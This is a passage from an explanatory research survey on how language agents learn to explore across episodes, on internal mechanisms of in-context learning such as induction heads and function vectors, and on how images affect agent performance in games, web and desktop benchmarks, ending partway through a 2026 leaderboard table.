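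The model's main weakness was exploration. It nearly always avoided the holes, but it often walked the same loop until it ran out of moves, without ever seeing the part of the map that held the goal. The theory in the previous section predicts this, because the training credited a move only with rewards from the same episode, so exploring for the benefit of a later episode brought no reward. Rentschler and Roberts suggested that crediting moves with rewards from future episodes might help.

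### Crediting early attempts with later success

Later in 2025, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, presented LaMer, which does this. LaMer gives an agent up to three linked attempts at each training task and stops when one succeeds. An action in the first attempt receives the credit

g₁ + γ g₂ + γ² g₃

where g₁ is the reward from that action to the end of the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the whole second and third attempts. Rewards within an attempt can also count for less the later they come. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later attempts matter. At γ = 0 only the current attempt counts, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 0.6.

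In a made-up example, success is worth 1, and a familiar strategy succeeds 30 per cent of the time but teaches the agent nothing. The agent can instead spend an attempt probing, which always fails but guarantees success on the next attempt. Ordinary training values the familiar strategy at 0.3 and the probe at 0. With γ = 0.6, using the familiar strategy up to three times is worth about 0.48 and probing first is worth 0.6, so training favours the probe. With γ = 0.3, the figures are about 0.38 and 0.3, so training favours the familiar strategy. Jiang and colleagues found that the best γ depends on the task. A γ of 0.6 worked best on two of their tasks, while 0.9 worked better on MineSweeper, where hidden information matters a great deal.

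Between attempts, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, and both go into its input. LaMer also trains this writing by giving each reflection the reward from the next attempt.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, both ways. Reinforcement learning of this kind generates a group of attempts at a task and reinforces what the better ones did. LaMer's groups held eight series of three linked attempts, and the ordinary groups held 24 independent attempts, so each update used the same number of attempts. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because linked attempts have to run one after another.

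The tests used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, where the player deduces which squares hide mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The figures are percentages of tasks solved. "Notes" means the agent's earlier attempts and reflections.

| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with reflections, up to 3 attempts | 12.1 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
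| Ordinary training, 1 attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary training, up to 3 attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary training with notes, up to 3 attempts | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, 1 attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, up to 3 attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Over three attempts, LaMer beat the best of four ordinary methods by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) But the ordinary agent had no record of its earlier attempts, so it could not have learned from them. Comparing LaMer with an ordinary agent that has the same kind of notes gives a better estimate of what the training itself added. LaMer's lead is then 8 points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 15 on Webshop, where the notes lowered the ordinary agent's score.

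On the first attempt, LaMer did about 8 points worse than the ordinary agent on MineSweeper and 6 points worse on Webshop. As the theory predicts, an agent that explores gives up some immediate success. The ordinary agent would be better for someone who needs the job done right the first time.

On Sokoban, the written reflections mattered as much as the training objective. When Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer with only the raw record of past attempts, it solved 34.8 per cent of the puzzles, fewer than the ordinary agent. The player can see the whole Sokoban puzzle, so exploring reveals little, and the gain with reflections seems to come from better planning after a mistake. On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer beat the ordinary agent with the raw record alone. It did best on all three tasks with reflections and no raw record, possibly because the reflections were shorter and more focused.

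LaMer kept its advantage on harder versions of the training games, leading by 10 points on the most difficult Sokoban boards and 5 on the most difficult MineSweeper boards. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house, and tested them on two others. LaMer solved 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1 for ordinary training, and 50.2 per cent of tasks that involved moving two objects, against 36.0. These gains are large, but the new chores were similar to the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere. Cooling an object takes much the same steps. LaMer's lead on the cooling tasks was also about the same as its lead on cleaning tasks, which were in the training set.

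The paper's title attributes exploration to the agents, and Jiang and colleagues support this by measuring how varied the agents' attempts were. Ordinary training made the model repeat itself, while LaMer preserved more of its original variety. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a general objection to treating variety as curiosity, because an agent can vary its actions at random, whereas a curious agent picks the action from which it expects to learn most. They propose testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for the task. Higher success on later attempts shows that the LaMer-trained model found out something useful, but the variety of its attempts doesn't show that it chose actions in order to learn.

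### Tests on games outside the training set

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (February 2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on five games (rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack) and tested them on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their method, ORBIT, rewards models for the number of successes over three episodes, while the comparison agent trained on the same games one episode at a time. ORBIT has no reflection step, so it isolates the effect of training over several episodes better than LaMer does.

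By the third episode, the ORBIT model with 8 billion weights solved 55 per cent of the mazes, compared with 45 per cent for the model given ordinary training and 22 per cent for the original model. On Mastermind it solved 59 per cent, compared with 21 per cent after ordinary training and 27 per cent for the original model, so ordinary training on other games had made the model slightly worse at Mastermind. An ORBIT model with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model from late 2025 that had not been trained this way.

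Mastermind resembles Wordle, one of the training games, because in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets feedback on each guess. The maze is less like the training games, and ORBIT's lead over ordinary training was smaller there, at 10 points compared with 38 in Mastermind. Lin and colleagues also counted how many new places the agents visited in the maze after failing once. The original model visited 1.6, the agent with ordinary training 4.1 and ORBIT 4.7, so most of the extra exploration came with ordinary training.

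Lin and colleagues gave their agents the same task three times, but at work the next task is usually related to the last one rather than identical. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of ten games that share a hidden pattern. In each game of one sequence, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. The answer is always one of the same few numbers, which the agent could notice after several games.

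Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often failed to use such patterns. In one sequence, where the numbers could go up to 10,365, Gemini identified that the previous nine had all fallen between 1,461 and 2,278, but it still guessed 5,365, the midpoint of the full range. The example shows that a model can identify a pattern without using it, though newer models may do better.

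Mittal and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on whole sequences of games and another on single games. The sequence-trained model earned 39 per cent more reward on average, and 26 per cent more when a familiar game had a new hidden pattern. They then trained on three games and tested on a fourth, where the sequence-trained model beat the original model by only 14 per cent. They did not include the model trained on single games in that test, so some of that gain may reflect better play in general rather than better adaptation. After training on the other three games, the model still did slightly worse on its tenth game of number guessing than on its first.

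In another experiment, one agent played the first few games and a second agent took over with the full record, which separates gathering information from using it. In number guessing, letting the sequence-trained agent finish raised the reward from the remaining games by 13 to 30 per cent, compared with 1 to 17 per cent for letting it start. Training for this game therefore mainly taught the model to use what it had seen, though the balance differed in other games.

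Other recent work extends the method to new settings. *MAGE* (2026) trains language models over several games against the same opponent, drawn from a pool, and bases the reward on the last game. *METTA* (2026) reports success rates up to about 40 points above other methods in simulated robot-arm tasks, on families of tasks held out from training. Singla and colleagues meta-trained an agent to adapt from a written instruction and compared it with an agent that received the same instructions but no meta-training. The meta-trained agent did better on unseen tasks in a small grid world, so the instructions alone did not account for its success.

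### In-context learning without meta-training

GPT-3's in-context learning showed that a model can learn to adapt without meta-training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues investigated where this ability comes from. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, varying the statistics of the data but not the training goal.

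In-context learning appeared when the training data were "bursty", meaning that a character was likely to come up again soon after it first appeared, and when there were many different characters, most of them rare. It was stronger when the same character could have different labels in different sequences. In such data, looking back at the recent sequence works better than memorising a label for each character. Ordinary text has similar statistics. A surname may be absent from most documents and appear twenty times in one, and a word such as "bank" changes meaning with its context. The type of network also mattered, since the recurrent networks tested did not learn in context from the same data.

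Pretraining on text can partly replace meta-training. Llama and Qwen could already learn from their input before meta-training, so the experiments with them measure how much meta-training improves an existing ability. AdA was not pretrained on text, so it is better evidence that meta-training can produce the ability by itself.

Pretraining seems less reliable at teaching models to learn from their own trial and error. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, reflections barely helped the untrained Qwen model, and its success rate on Sokoban was slightly lower with them. Examples in a prompt already contain the information the model needs, but an agent in an unfamiliar game has to find that information itself and then work out which of its moves led to the result.

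### What small simulated worlds leave out

These experiments measure what an agent can do unaided. The designers specified the goal in every task, so the experiments do not test which goals an agent would choose. They also do not test whether people would let it work unsupervised. The effects of learning to learn and of vision are hard to separate, because AdA received images throughout, while LaMer and the later language-model experiments on games used only text. None of these studies compared all four combinations of having or lacking each ability.

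The worlds also make learning unusually easy. A program reports whether each attempt succeeded, and the agent can immediately try the same task again, or one with the same hidden pattern. An agent that writes a report for a consultant may never find out whether its advice was good. The Llama model practised on 20 to 40 short games per map and the Qwen models on series of three to ten. The largest of these models had 14 billion weights. Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes because the full record had to fit into the model's input. In a job that lasts a week, an agent has far more to remember, and a failure has many more possible causes.

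Mistakes in these worlds also carry almost no penalty. In LaMer, a failed attempt earns 0 and a success earns 10, so the only penalty for a failure is that the eventual success counts for less. An agent trained this way in Webshop can learn about the shop by buying the wrong shoes and starting again, whereas a real shop would send the shoes to the customer. Rentschler and Roberts recommend keeping adaptive agents in closed test environments for now. To make such agents work elsewhere, developers would have to penalise harmful experiments during training, and the agent would have to recognise harmful experiments before trying them.

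## What is found inside models that adapt

A model that does a task from a few examples may be learning the task, or it may be recognising one it already knows. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model answers "dirty". Its training data contained thousands of opposites, so the examples may only indicate which skill to use. Recognition alone would not help an agent with a task that its training did not cover.

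Researchers often can't tell the two apart from success rates, so they study the computation inside the model. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each layer updates these vectors, and components called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. Researchers can switch off a head or overwrite a vector partway through the computation, then see how the output changes.

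### Copying a pattern from earlier in the input

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the input. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it works. Suppose a text mentions "Tanya Okafor" and later reaches "Tanya" again, and that each name is one token. Two heads then produce the prediction "Okafor":

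1. A previous-token head adds to each token's vector a record of the token just before it. The vector for "Okafor" now records that it follows "Tanya".
2. At the second "Tanya", an induction head in a later layer searches for vectors that record following "Tanya", and finds "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies that token's identity forward, which raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

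The induction head relies on information that an earlier layer has written, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. It works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences, where the model cannot have memorised the pair, so the model is learning in a modest sense.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. In small models, switching these heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together.

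Earlier work on induction heads measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as doing a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested tasks with ten examples on 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads, and more so in larger models. When the researchers switched off induction heads but kept the function-vector heads, models with over 1 billion weights did about as well as when they lost random heads. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, so the copying that induction heads do may be a step towards the more capable mechanism.

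Copying still matters when the task is to continue a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance.

### Capturing a task as a vector

Function-vector heads are named after a finding that two groups published in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the vector of the last arrow at a middle layer. When they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector with the saved one, the model output "Yellow".

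Across 18 simple tasks, models given the vector instead of examples kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they reached with examples. With neither, they kept only 10 to 20 per cent. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77 per cent of the time.

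Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced information about the task to a small set of attention heads and added up their outputs to make a "function vector". The vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 (70 billion weights) on six tasks without examples from 8 to 84 per cent, counting only questions the model could answer when given examples. The vector for giving a word's opposite also worked in ordinary sentences.

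Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure but does not carry it out. This suggests that the model is recognizing a task it has already learned, at least for tasks like these. A model can't learn that Paris is the capital of France from examples of other countries and their capitals, so that knowledge must already be in its weights.

The vector also depends on how the examples are laid out. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied models of up to 72 billion weights and found that function vectors for the same task were almost unrelated when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. When they inserted a multiple-choice vector for opposites while a model was processing "salty", it mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, as if an answer option were about to follow. Other heads held a more general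 representation of opposites, which raised the probability of "sweet" in any layout, but those heads did not drive in-context learning. A model can therefore have a general representation of a concept and still rely on one tied to the layout when it works from examples.

### Recognising and learning in the same model

One way to test whether a model learns from examples is to reverse their labels, so that happy film reviews are marked "negative" and angry ones "positive". A model that learns from the examples will reverse its own labels, while one that merely recognises the task will keep the usual ones. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes this test on eight sets of texts and reports that models often switched between the two behaviours. On IMDB film reviews, small models consistently kept the usual labels, while large ones often followed the examples.

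Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found separate attention heads for two parts of in-context learning in six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Some heads identify the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and others work out which label fits a given text. Most induction heads belong to the first group. Recognition here has a narrower meaning than knowing a whole task from training, but the finding shows that one model can combine both processes.

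Models are less able to rely on recognising a familiar task when the rule is arbitrary. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave small models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B and asked for the label of a fifth pair. The hidden rule might be that pairs with a sum above 7 are labelled A. Some attention heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Switching off the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. That model had picked up more from the examples than its original answers showed, but even with the heads switched off it had barely learned the rules.

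### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied when training produces a model that can learn new tasks rather than only recognise tasks it was trained on. Their model predicted a number from eight inputs. In each task, a hidden set of multipliers determined how much each input counted, and the model saw up to 16 noisy examples.

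A made-up version with one input shows how the two strategies differ. Suppose every training task multiplied the input by either 1 or 3, and a new task multiplies it by 2.5. With more examples, a recogniser settles on 3, the nearest multiplier from training, while a learner settles on 2.5.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like the recogniser, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually became more like the learner. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks made the model more like the recogniser. Above it, further training made the model more like the learner, even though a recogniser would have scored better on the training tasks. This departs from the Bayesian account of meta-learning, in which the ideal network bases its predictions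 only on the tasks it was trained on.

More data without more variety can make a model worse at new tasks. But training doesn't have to include anything close to every possible task. Each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of inputs, the threshold number of training tasks only about doubled, although the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. In small models, adding capacity raised the threshold. Similarly, the larger version of DeepMind's AdA lost more performance when the pool of training tasks was smaller.

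Later, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift in every setting tested, including one about drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) shows that the range of the training tasks must also pass a threshold, because many tasks from one narrow region still produce a specialist. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), timing also matters because learners first pick up the average training task, then a general solution, and only then memorise the individual tasks.

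No one has found the equivalent threshold for language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

### The same task in words and pictures

If a model represents a task the same way whether the examples are words or pictures, it could learn the task in one form and apply it in the other. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested this on three models that take in text and images. One of their six tasks was to name the flavour of a food. They took the task vector, the model's internal representation of the task, from five text examples such as "Strawberry: sweet", and inserted it into the model while it processed a picture of another food.

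The table gives the average percentage of correct answers about pictures. Repeating the most common answer from the examples would score 14 per cent. LLaVA-v1.5 cannot learn from image examples.

| How the model received the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples in the prompt | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Vector from text examples | 32 | 31 | 51 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18 | 43 |
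| Vector from image examples | – | 20 | 31 |

Vectors made from text worked on pictures, and worked better than vectors made from image examples. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give a noisier vector because the model must first recognise what each picture shows. In the middle layers, the vectors grouped by task rather than by modality.

LLaVA and Idefics2 were built on language models that handled only text. Vectors from those text-only models gave 37 and 52 per cent correct answers on pictures, and so worked at least as well as vectors from the finished models. A task representation learned from text alone can therefore still work after developers add vision to the model.

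This is good evidence for a shared representation, but the vectors were similar, not identical. The text and image examples also had the same question-and-answer layout, and Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest that the match might have been weaker if the layouts had differed.

The first row shows that a shared representation is not enough. With text examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing and often described the image instead of doing the task. They had the information to form a useful vector, but they did not apply that vector to the image until the researchers inserted it.

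Models can have particular trouble learning from example images. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) reports that some models did better when the researchers removed the example images and left only the captions. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) found that only a few attention heads focus noticeably on the examples, and that these focus even less on images than on text. In the earlier illustration with coloured doors, an agent had to remember which colours had failed. A model that can see colours and learn from text might still fail there if it doesn't learn from what it sees. These studies used fairly small open models, and the strongest current models may do better.

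### Signals of surprise in trial and error

A standard way to work out which actions led to a reward uses the reward-prediction error:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value expected beforehand)

Here "value" means the total future reward an agent expects, and γ, as before, reduces the weight of later rewards. If an agent values a move at 3 points and the move leads to a position it values at 5, then with γ = 1 and no immediate reward the error is +2, so the agent raises its estimate of that move.

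In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. In one game, the model chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. It often found the best route within 30 episodes, while Llama 3 8B stayed at about chance.

The researchers trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature rose and fell with the reward-prediction error (correlation 0.58). When they switched this feature off, the model played significantly worse. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that the feature affects the model's choices.

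The model also had features that resembled prediction errors in a test without rewards, in which it read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Switching off the feature that matched them most closely lowered its accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. The same kind of computation may therefore help with prediction in general. The signal found in the game does not show that the model has a goal of its own, since the instructions told it to maximise reward.

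Demircan and colleagues studied one model and needed a new feature-finding network for each task. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports related signals in a small number of neurons while models reason through problems. To measure the error, the researchers stopped at the end of each paragraph, had the model finish its answer many times from there, and recorded how much its chance of success had changed. They then trained a small predictor, called a probe, to read that change from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

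### From single answers to long jobs

In the experiments, even models with about 70 billion weights usually had to produce only a word or a move. Hendel and colleagues note that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. If an agent spent a week reconciling a company's accounts, finding a vector for that task on Monday would not show whether the agent was still doing it on Friday. Olsson and colleagues warn that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long input harder to anticipate.

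Inserting a vector can also redirect a model. Luo and colleagues asked a model to invent something about a picture, such as a book title, and put a conflicting instruction in its general settings. The model followed the conflicting instruction 6 per cent of the time. Inserting the same instruction as a vector raised this to 65 per cent. Developers might one day use this method to correct an agent during a job, but the experiment covered only single answers, and the model still failed to follow the inserted instruction about a third of the time.

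## Experiments that add or remove sight in games, on web pages and on desktops

Researchers have measured how sight affects an agent's performance by running it on the same tasks with and without images. Some studies add images to a text description, which by Blackwell's theorem can't hurt an ideal agent. Others replace the text with images, in which case the theorem may not guarantee this.

Most of these comparisons were made in 2024, and their scores are out of date. They are still useful because the leading desktop test of 2026 gives every model screenshots, so it does not compare models with and without sight.

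### Games with and without pictures

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games. They range in difficulty from BabyAI, where the player follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball" on a small grid, to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. In one condition, the model read a description of its surroundings, for example that there was a wall five steps ahead. In the other, it also received a picture of the current state. The table shows average progress through the games, as a percentage.

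| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

Pictures apparently hurt GPT-4o and both Llama models, while Claude's gain was about the size of the statistical noise. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain probably comes from a difference in which games were counted. One of the six games, TextWorld, has no pictures, so the scores with pictures appear to cover only the other five. Gemini scored 0 on TextWorld because Google's software flagged the prompts as unsafe. If every game counts equally, leaving TextWorld out raises Gemini's text score to about 25.2, almost the same as its score with pictures. GPT-4o was among the best models on TextWorld, so leaving that game out may also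 explain part of its fall.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest that many models had learned to describe ordinary photographs rather than to act on pictures of grids, and that Claude benefited from training on computer use, but they did not test either explanation. Because the text already contained most of what the picture showed, BALROG measured whether a largely redundant picture distracts a model, not how much sight helps when the text is incomplete.

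### How an agent operates a screen

In a game, the agent picks from a short list of moves. To use ordinary software, it has to work the mouse and keyboard. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, built a test in which agents do this on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each task. With screenshots as input, the agent works in a loop:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, along with the user's request and the last few screenshots and actions.
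2. The model decides what to do next and finds the element it needs in the image, such as a "Save" button. Researchers call this step grounding.
3. The model writes an action, such as a click 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top, and the harness carries it out.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot. The model can now check whether the click had the intended effect, and either continue or try something else.
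5. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or impossible, or when it reaches the limit on steps.

A program then examines the resulting files and settings, so an agent gets no credit just for reporting success. Nothing forces the model to do the check in step 4 properly. If a click missed the button and the model doesn't notice, it may continue as though the file had been saved.

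Mouse and keyboard actions work in almost any program with a screen. Earlier web agents were limited to a list of permitted actions, which might include clicking and typing but not right-clicking. The wider action space also makes each action harder to get right. An agent choosing from a numbered list of 50 buttons has 50 possible clicks, while one choosing a point on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million.

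An agent can find elements on a screen without sight by reading an accessibility tree, a structured text list of what is on the screen. Browsers and operating systems can supply this list, which was designed for screen readers and similar aids. It can give each element's name, text, position and size, so the agent can click a button without seeing it. But the agent can't tell the colour of a shirt in a product photograph unless someone has written the colour down.

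### Screenshots against text on web pages and desktops

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems on 910 tasks like choosing that shirt, set in a shop, a discussion forum and a site for classified advertisements. All of them require understanding images. GPT-4 completed 7.3 per cent when it read only the accessibility tree, and 12.8 per cent when a separate model added a written caption to every picture. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, also received a screenshot and completed 15.1 per cent. Drawing a numbered box around each element, so that the model could name a number instead of locating the element, raised this to 16.4 per cent. College students completed 88.7 per cent of a sample of the tasks.

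Images clearly helped, but captions accounted for 5.5 of the 7.8 points gained by adding captions and screenshots to text. A model that could not see did much better once another model had described the pictures. It had mostly lacked the information in them, and the written descriptions supplied a good part of that. Koh and colleagues chose only tasks that called for sight, so their results don't show how often an agent needs it on the web in general.

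Xie and colleagues did not select OSWorld's tasks for this purpose. The 369 tasks involve ordinary programs for work such as editing spreadsheets, managing email and browsing the web. The researchers tested several models with four kinds of input, and the table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The first column shows results for GPT-4 with the accessibility tree alone and for GPT-4V with the other three inputs.

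| Input | GPT-4 and GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 12.2 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Screenshot | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Both | 12.2 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes and their text | 11.8 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

For the GPT models, adding a screenshot to the tree made almost no difference, and replacing the tree with a screenshot cut success by more than half. Grounding is a likely reason, because the tree gives each element's position in numbers, while a model working from a screenshot has to estimate it. Numbered boxes brought GPT-4V nearly back to its earlier score but did not help GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suspect that the boxes add clutter on busy screens such as spreadsheets, where every cell may get one. The smaller differences mean little, since one percentage point is fewer than four tasks here.

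Despite these results, Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to be the best input in the long run. Some programs provide a poor accessibility tree or none, and a tree can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which leaves less room in the model's context window for everything else.

Computer science students completed 72.4 per cent of the OSWorld tasks. They had basic software skills but had not used the programs in the tasks before, so an experienced office worker might have scored higher.

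### The same puzzle as numbers and as a picture

Screenshots and accessibility trees contain different information, so it is hard to tell whether a model has trouble seeing or lacks information it needs. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by using 480 puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule, such as "remove the top and bottom objects", and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids either as pictures or as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, and an ideal solver would do equally well with both.

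The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved at medium reasoning effort. In two of the conditions, the model could also write and run Python programs.

| Model | Text | Picture | Text, with Python | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |

People working from pictures solved 73 per cent of the tasks. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in a picture, and a single wrong row makes the whole answer wrong. Python helped o3 most, probably because the model could use image-processing software to measure the picture instead of relying on its own sight.

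Beger and colleagues also had the models state each rule in words, which helps to separate understanding a puzzle from producing the answer. Given pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but solved only 29.2 per cent, and Gemini stated it for 23.5 per cent but solved only 5.8 per cent. So the models understood some of the puzzles they failed. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap inside smaller models, which could form a useful representation of a task from text but did not apply it to a picture.

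The scores on text, in contrast, overstated how well the models understood the puzzles. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers with text and Python came with a wrong rule or one the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7 per cent of people's correct answers. In the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Gemini ordered the shapes partly by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours, which a picture doesn't contain. The difference in understanding between text and pictures is probably smaller than the gap between the scores of 77 and 6, but still large.

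These models date from 2025. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of such puzzles, tested newer open models on 1,600 new puzzles. It gave them the grids only as text, so it can't show whether the weakness with pictures remains.

### How far computer use lagged in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated how far computer use lagged behind other work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on programming, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at about two minutes compared with about 100 minutes for software. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind.

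METR estimated these horizons from published scores and ran no new tests on computer use. For OSWorld it had only each model's overall score, which can't show how much difficulty rises with task length. So METR assumed the same relationship as in its software tests, where the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. It warns that this makes the OSWorld estimate very uncertain.

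Poor sight can't explain the whole gap, because horizons were about as short on WebArena, an earlier set of web tasks where agents read the page's structure as text. METR cites a finding by OSWorld's developers that inaccurate clicks caused 75 per cent of the failures they examined. This suggests a problem with grounding on the desktop, but it doesn't explain the poor results on WebArena.

Around the same time, the research group Epoch AI noted that the best OSWorld score was a little over 40 per cent and expected it to pass 85 per cent by the end of 2025. The score passed 85 per cent about seven months later than expected.

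### Scores on short and long desktop tasks in 2026

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results for a revised edition of OSWorld. On August 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0 per cent of the tasks using only screenshots. In the original study, no model reached 6 per cent with screenshots alone, and the students completed 72.4 per cent of the original tasks. The top entry, an agent that could write code as well as click, scored 90.2 per cent.

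Part of the rise came from higher step limits. The 2024 agents could take at most 15 steps per task, while Fable 5 could take 100. In Yutori's copy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 per cent with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 with 50 and 62.9 with 100. A higher limit gives an agent more chances to recover from a bad click, even if its vision is no better.

These tasks take a person about two minutes. The XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test longer work, with 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's instructions, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, fill in an old web form and respond to a message that arrives partway through.

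Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which allows two ways of scoring. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of an agent that explores new software, gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the agent's score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

strict score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

If each task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent always passed 26 of them, its partial score would be 96 and its strict score would be 0. The strict score is closer to what autonomy requires, because a person who receives an expense claim with one wrong figure still has to find the error.

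In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score on the list kept by Steel, a company that makes browser software for AI agents. The table shows some of the entries.

| Agent | Partial | Strict | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
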